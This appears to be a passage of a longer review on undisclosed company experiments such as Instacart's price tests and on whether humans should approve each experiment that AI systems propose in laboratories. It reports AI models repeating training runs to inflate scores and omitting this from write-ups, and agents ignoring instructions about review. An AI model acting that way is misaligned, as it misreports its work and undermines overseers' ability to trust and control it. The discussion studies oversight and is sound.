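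In one case the retailer had not chosen the experiment either. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices shown on Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

The tests also affected what shoppers believed about discounts. Everyone at one Safeway saw the same sale price of $4.99 for a bottle of ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. Groundwork Collaborative points out that a discount from a fictitious price can count as deceptive. Nobody paid more for the ketchup because of this, but some may have bought it because they thought the deal was better than it was.

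The findings came out on 9 December 2025. Reuters reported the following week that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, had questioned Instacart about the software. On 22 December, Instacart ended all tests of item prices and conceded that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that retailers and food brands may still test promotions and discounts on Instacart's customers.

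### Rules about personal data

In November 2025 New York began requiring companies to say when they use personal data to set a price. In January 2026 the state's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its algorithmic pricing and complained that the company had hidden its disclosures behind fine print. Maryland went further and, since 1 October 2026, has forbidden food retailers and delivery services to use people's personal data to charge them more, according to Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), a law firm's summary.

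In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published in August, the FTC said that a company is probably breaking the law if it personalises a price without clearly saying so when shoppers reasonably expect that price not to depend on their personal data. One of its examples is a grocery chain that charges a household more for milk because data show that several children live there. In late October the agency ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Walmart, to explain within 45 days how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, stresses that the orders are part of a study and not a finding that anyone broke the law.

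All these measures concern prices based on personal data, which Instacart says its tests didn't use. The new rules may therefore leave companies free to show people prices at random. But the FTC's reasoning could also cover random tests, because it is based on shoppers' expectation that anyone else looking at the same product at the same time would see the same price. Random prices violate that expectation just as personalised ones do. The FTC may also treat an undisclosed random test as deceptive under its general powers, though it doesn't discuss such a test in its proposal.

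Random tests can also help retailers personalise prices, because a retailer has to learn how people respond to different prices before it can charge each customer the most they will pay. Instacart has said that it does not set prices this way. A rule that covers only the final price would not restrict the experiments used to set it.

### Do people object to the experiment or to what it tests?

The best-known dispute over a secret company experiment began in 2014, when researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported that Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012. Some users saw fewer of their friends' cheerful posts and others saw fewer gloomy ones. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts then used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand. As in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, nobody had asked the users for consent. Cornell's ethics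 board had decided that it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment on its own. The journal that published the study later issued a statement of concern about the lack of informed consent and of any chance to opt out.

Defenders of company experiments think such anger is partly confused. A company may redesign its feed for everyone on a hunch and hear few complaints, but if it tries the new design on half its users to check for harm, people accuse it of treating them as guinea pigs. Michelle Meyer and colleagues tested this idea in 2019, in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to remember the safety steps that prevent deadly infections. Most people accepted printing the steps on doctors' badges, and most accepted displaying them on a poster. Considerably more people objected when the director assigned patients at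 random to one method or the other to find out which saved more lives.

If this aversion is real, it is harmful because it penalizes people who check whether their policies work. A director who gives everyone badges also risks patients' lives, but without learning whether the badges work.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averages can make people seem averse to experiments when nobody is. For example, two people might rate two policies out of five, each thinking an experiment is only as acceptable as the policy they like less.

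| | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment comparing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The experiment scores lower on average than either policy, even though neither person rates it below the policy they dislike. In their own studies of company experiments, Mislavsky and colleagues found that people disliked an experiment no more than its worst condition. On this view, a company that wants to avoid outrage should test only what it would defend as a policy for everyone.

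Meyer's group answered in 2020 with five studies in which each person rated both the policies and the experiment, which removes the problem with averages. Many participants still objected to an experiment after approving of both policies. Some of the aversion therefore seems real, at least in scenarios like the hospital's. But the reply from Mislavsky and colleagues probably explains a good part of the original result.

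It also fits the Facebook case fairly well. A plan to hide cheerful posts from everyone would have been unpopular too, so people could object to hiding them from some users without having any special dislike of experiments.

The Instacart tests fit neither account. Shoppers objected to paying more than someone else for the same box of eggs at the same time, which happens only in the experiment. Few would protest if everyone paid $4.59, or if everyone paid $4.69. In a survey that James cites, 72% of recent Instacart users did not want the company to charge people different prices for any reason. Their objection makes sense, because the comparison itself introduces the unfairness.

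Retailers could avoid charging people in the same shop different prices for the same eggs by changing the price for the whole shop at once and comparing shops or weeks. Such a test needs more data, since shops and weeks differ in many other ways.

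## Does human approval of each experiment make it safer or better?

Approval makes an experiment safer when the reviewer knows about a danger that the software has missed and has time to think about it. A reviewer with hundreds of proposals to read may lack both the knowledge and the time, and a fixed limit on the experiments may then stop more hazards than the reviewer would. Approval is less likely to make the experiments better, because software already chooses some kinds of experiment more efficiently than experts do.

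### The case for letting the AI choose

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing experiments for eight AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data for a language model. The expert or model described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for everyone, ran it and reported the results. The comparison therefore tested skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, not programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, and only the best expert attempt counted.

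Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, so on average it needed about 43% as much computing time to reach the same score. The size of this lead is quite uncertain because results varied so much between tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

The models had a weakness that a reviewer might correct. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could mistake luck for progress. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no truly new component in any of the models' experiments, but the experts' final entries didn't contain one either.

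Much simpler software has beaten chemists in a similar contest. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes how Abigail Doyle's group turned a reaction screen into a computer game. The group had already measured the yield under all 1,728 possible conditions. Fifty expert chemists each chose five experiments per simulated workday, for up to 20 days, and the group ran Bayesian optimisation on the same game 50 times.

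The chemists did better in the first round, presumably because they could draw on their knowledge of chemistry and the software had no results to learn from. By the third day the software was ahead on average, and it usually reached a yield of nearly 100% within ten days. It found the best conditions in every game, while many chemists stopped early because they wrongly thought they had already found the best conditions.

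The group then used the software on a real reaction common in drug development. The standard conditions gave a yield of 60%. After 40 experiments, the software had found three sets of conditions that gave 99%. Chemists had picked the reagents, solvents and temperatures, and the software chose from their 180,000 combinations. Benjamin Shields, who designed the software, said in Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021) that human expertise would always be valuable in some cases, and he gave users ways to add what they knew.

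Optimisation software has also done well in other campaigns. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) reports one that tested 107 of 4,500 possible formulations and raised the best yield from 71% to 88%, while random sampling reached 75%. According to *The Promise and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, another optimiser roughly doubled the average yield that experts had achieved after years of work on the same problem. Researchers are more likely to publish successful campaigns, so these examples probably overstate how well the software performs. The game is better evidence because the chemists and the software faced the same problem with the same budget.

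### An invention that did not come

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still could not match it.

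Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them.

A person approving these runs one at a time might well have welcomed them, since repeating an experiment is normally good practice. The problem is visible only when somebody compares the whole series with the write-up, so approving each experiment would have been a poor defence against this misconduct, if misconduct is the right word.

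The two studies do not really conflict. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem and a reliable score to improve, whereas Epoch AI wanted a new idea. TasteVal also included a newer model. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without a score. Still, one would expect a drop, because most scientists have to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

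AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that kept pursuing unpromising ideas after negative feedback and ignored explicit instructions about how often to have other AI tools review their work. A laboratory that relies on an agent to ask for approval should therefore use software to enforce that requirement.

### From computing to chemistry and medicine

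The findings from computing should carry over best to laboratories where experiments are quick and cheap and produce reliable scores. Scoring an entry in TasteVal typically took less than ten minutes, and a bad experiment wasted only computing time. Reaction screening is often similar, and the chemistry game suggests that efficient software has an advantage there too.

Physical experiments add the risk that the system's model of the world is wrong. In his AI research newsletter, Jack Clark describes a test in which agents had to work out how a material conducts heat. They could design four experiments and use a simulator, but the simulator sometimes left out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides. In those cases, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The best AI models can therefore overcome a flawed simulator at least sometimes, but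 a laboratory can't assume that a cheaper AI model will.

Biology is even harder. *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* (Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, 2026) points out that living cells behave differently in a large tank than in a small tube, so a good choice in screening may be a bad one in manufacturing. In medicine, results can take weeks, and a trial cannot use 40 patients to find out how noisy its measurements are. There seems to be no contest like TasteVal in which AI agents and doctors choose doses for real patients.

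Efficiency would matter more in medicine. If an expert's plan needed 100 mice, a system 2.3 times as efficient would need about 43 to get the same answer. Nobody has shown that the figure from TasteVal applies to mice, but if people choose worse experiments than the system would, requiring them to choose every one could harm animals or patients.

None of these contests measured safety. No condition in the chemistry game could injure a player, and the experts in TasteVal could not break anything. A system could win both and still operate a pressure vessel unsafely. The systems' better choices are therefore an argument against using human approval to improve results, but they don't show whether a reviewer would catch a dangerous experiment.

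### What a reviewer catches

People tend to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events. Students whose aid failed to point out those events responded correctly to only 59%, although their gauges showed everything they needed.

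Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by an AI's wrong suggestion, but it doesn't fully protect them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got 20% right and the most experienced got 46% right.

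Rare dangers are hard to spot even without a misleading suggestion. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a little like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone who approves experiments all day is in the second situation, because nearly all the proposals are harmless.

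A good explanation may not help either. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025), a language model gave a detailed rationale for each experiment it suggested. A chemist could use the rationale to find a false assumption. But Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not the answer was right.

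A reviewer can improve the choice of experiments only if they know something the algorithm does not and act on it. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) simulated several kinds of people choosing among an algorithm's suggestions. The "trusting" practitioner always took the top suggestion, which gave the same result as having no person there.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Approving an experiment is a decision, and the combination did relatively badly on tasks that involved making decisions.

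Later studies mostly fit this pattern. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 managed written patient cases better than doctors without it, but about as well as GPT-4 alone. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce faults such as deception in language models. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents did no better when they started with the researchers' ideas.

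Reviewers also disagree about which experiments are worth doing. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and recorded which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Although it looked for pairs on which people agreed, it estimated that other researchers would share the recorded preference only 77% of the time. If two qualified reviewers would often approve different experiments, approval depends partly on who reviews the proposal.

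Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the required oversight. He also argued that these policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifting blame onto the people who supervise them. He proposed instead that agencies be required to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

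A laboratory could fairly easily estimate how often its reviewer catches hazards by planting known ones among the proposals. If the reviewer caught 16 out of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Even this rough figure would be more than most laboratories have. It would not measure whether anyone acts on the reviewer's objections, and OpenAI overrode the doubts of people who tested GPT-4o. The reviewer also has to be looking for the right thing, which the Zurich researchers were not when they read comments that used invented identities and posted them.

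### A thousand proposals

If an agent proposes 1,000 experiments, 10 of them hazardous, and a reviewer who reads them all catches 80% of the hazardous ones, two hazardous experiments will still run.

Suppose the laboratory replaces this review with a fixed limit, such as a maximum temperature for each reagent. The limit stops nine of the ten hazardous experiments, along with 40 harmless ones that break it. The reviewer reads only these 49 exceptions, so the hazardous experiment that the limit misses runs without review. But the reviewer has about a twentieth of the work, and nearly one in five of the proposals they read is now dangerous, so it should be easier to stay alert.

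This works only if the reviewer can't approve exceptions too easily. If the reviewer can release what the limit blocked, and again recognises only 80% of the hazards, an average of 1.8 of the nine blocked hazards will get through. With the one the limit missed, that makes 2.8, which is worse than having no limit and reading everything. The reviewer would have to recognise at least eight of the nine to do as well as with no limit.

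The laboratory could also keep the limit and have the reviewer read the 951 proposals that pass it. If the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching the one remaining hazard, an average of 0.2 hazardous experiments will run. But if the reviewer misses the same hazards as the limit, the hazardous experiment will still run.

| Arrangement | Proposals the reviewer reads | Hazardous experiments that run |
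|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Limit; reviewer cannot release exceptions | 49 | 1 |
| Limit; reviewer can release exceptions | 49 | 2.8 |
| Limit, then review of everything that passes, with independent misses | 951 | 0.2 |
| The same, but both miss the same hazards | 951 | 1 |

The last row is probably closer to ordinary practice than the one above it, because the same chemist often sets the limits and approves the experiments. The chemist in the earlier example did not foresee the toxic gas, so they set no limit on it and would also approve the run at 80 °C. A review by a colleague who had worked with that reagent would be more useful than a second review by the same chemist.

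The figure of 0.2 is also optimistic, because only one in 951 of the proposals that pass the limit is hazardous, and Wolfe's results suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when they are that rare. At three minutes each, reviewing 951 proposals would take almost 48 hours. That could be worthwhile if the hazardous experiment might kill someone, but clearly not if it would only ruin a sample.

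Reading only exceptions also has a long-term drawback. da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, recall the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that when a machine does the routine work, people lose the practice they need to deal with its rare failures. A young chemist who sees only the 49 exceptions may never learn what a normal run looks like. The laboratory might have to give its staff some experiments to choose and run themselves, even if the software would choose better.

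Reviewers can do better with the right information. In *CIME4R*, chemists took over a campaign after four rounds of Bayesian optimisation, using a display that showed which conditions the software had tested and where its predictions were uncertain. All of them chose at least one experiment with a ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst's metal) from a group the software had not tried. However, they could see the whole campaign and were planning the next batch, rather than approving proposals one at a time.

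### Someone to answer for it

Some people would want a human to approve a risky experiment even if the human made more mistakes than the software. They think anyone put at risk is owed a person who can explain the decision, and who can apologise, pay compensation or lose a job if it was wrong. The philosopher Robert Sparrow similarly argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a death that a sufficiently autonomous weapon chose to cause.

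Laboratories differ from battlefields, but the argument has some force for patients and technicians, who also bear risks that somebody else chose. It does not depend on how accurate the software is, so TasteVal cannot refute it. Da Silva and colleagues make a related argument that trust in science requires accountable people and institutions as well as reliable code. Their evidence is a little weak, because for one of their two examples of successful human oversight they cite a paper with the same title and lead authors as the disputed A-Lab paper.

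The best reply is that signing an approval doesn't make someone responsible if they don't understand what they are approving. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Green's objection about shifting blame is similar. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) want at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

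Suppose a vessel bursts on the 412th run of a campaign and injures a technician, who asks why anyone allowed the run. A reviewer who approved each run might have to say that the proposal looked like the previous 411. A chemist who set the limits could say that the pressure had never risen by more than 0.05 bar per degree, and explain why it seemed safe to assume that would continue. The chemist may have been wrong, even negligent, but the technician could dispute that reasoning.

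The argument from answerability supports having a responsible person, but that person need not approve every experiment. Someone who approves a whole campaign, as the Toronto researcher did, can answer for its limits if they understand what those limits are. The case for approving each experiment is stronger when the risk falls on a particular person whom the approver knows something about. A doctor who approves a dose for one patient can consider that patient's kidney function and last night's fever, and can explain the decision to the patient beforehand.

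### Goals, limits and fuller autonomy

Many scientists who insist on human control do not want to approve every step. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher, told the trade publication GEN that a fully self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. Cong wants people to set the objectives and constraints, manage the risks and interpret the results, while AI carries out the experiments. Cong also recommends telling the AI to get human approval for anything not explicitly in the protocol. That rule is sensible as long as the laboratory's software enforces it.

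Helleckes and colleagues would build such checks into the laboratory. Their design states when the system may act and when it may only suggest, and it requires a person to step in whenever a measurement falls outside the expected range. They are cautious because they think it possible, though unlikely, that an unattended laboratory could make a virus more harmful. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* similarly reserves "high-consequence decisions" for people. An opinion piece in Chemistry World that also promotes a software company's webinars would leave people to weigh competing objectives, decide when to stop, and judge how to proceed safely if the data favour higher temperatures.

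Others would give up more control. In 2021, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed that researchers build an AI system that could make Nobel-worthy discoveries largely on its own by 2050. Kitano asks whether people need to pick the important questions at all, since a machine might test far more hypotheses than any human would think worth testing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest more cautiously that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems with well-defined tests.

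These two groups disagree mainly about who should choose the questions and interpret the results. Kitano's machine would test hypotheses that people consider pointless, which has little downside in a simulation. In an animal laboratory, somebody would have to justify each of those tests to an animal care committee, and the machine's policy of testing everything would be a weak justification.
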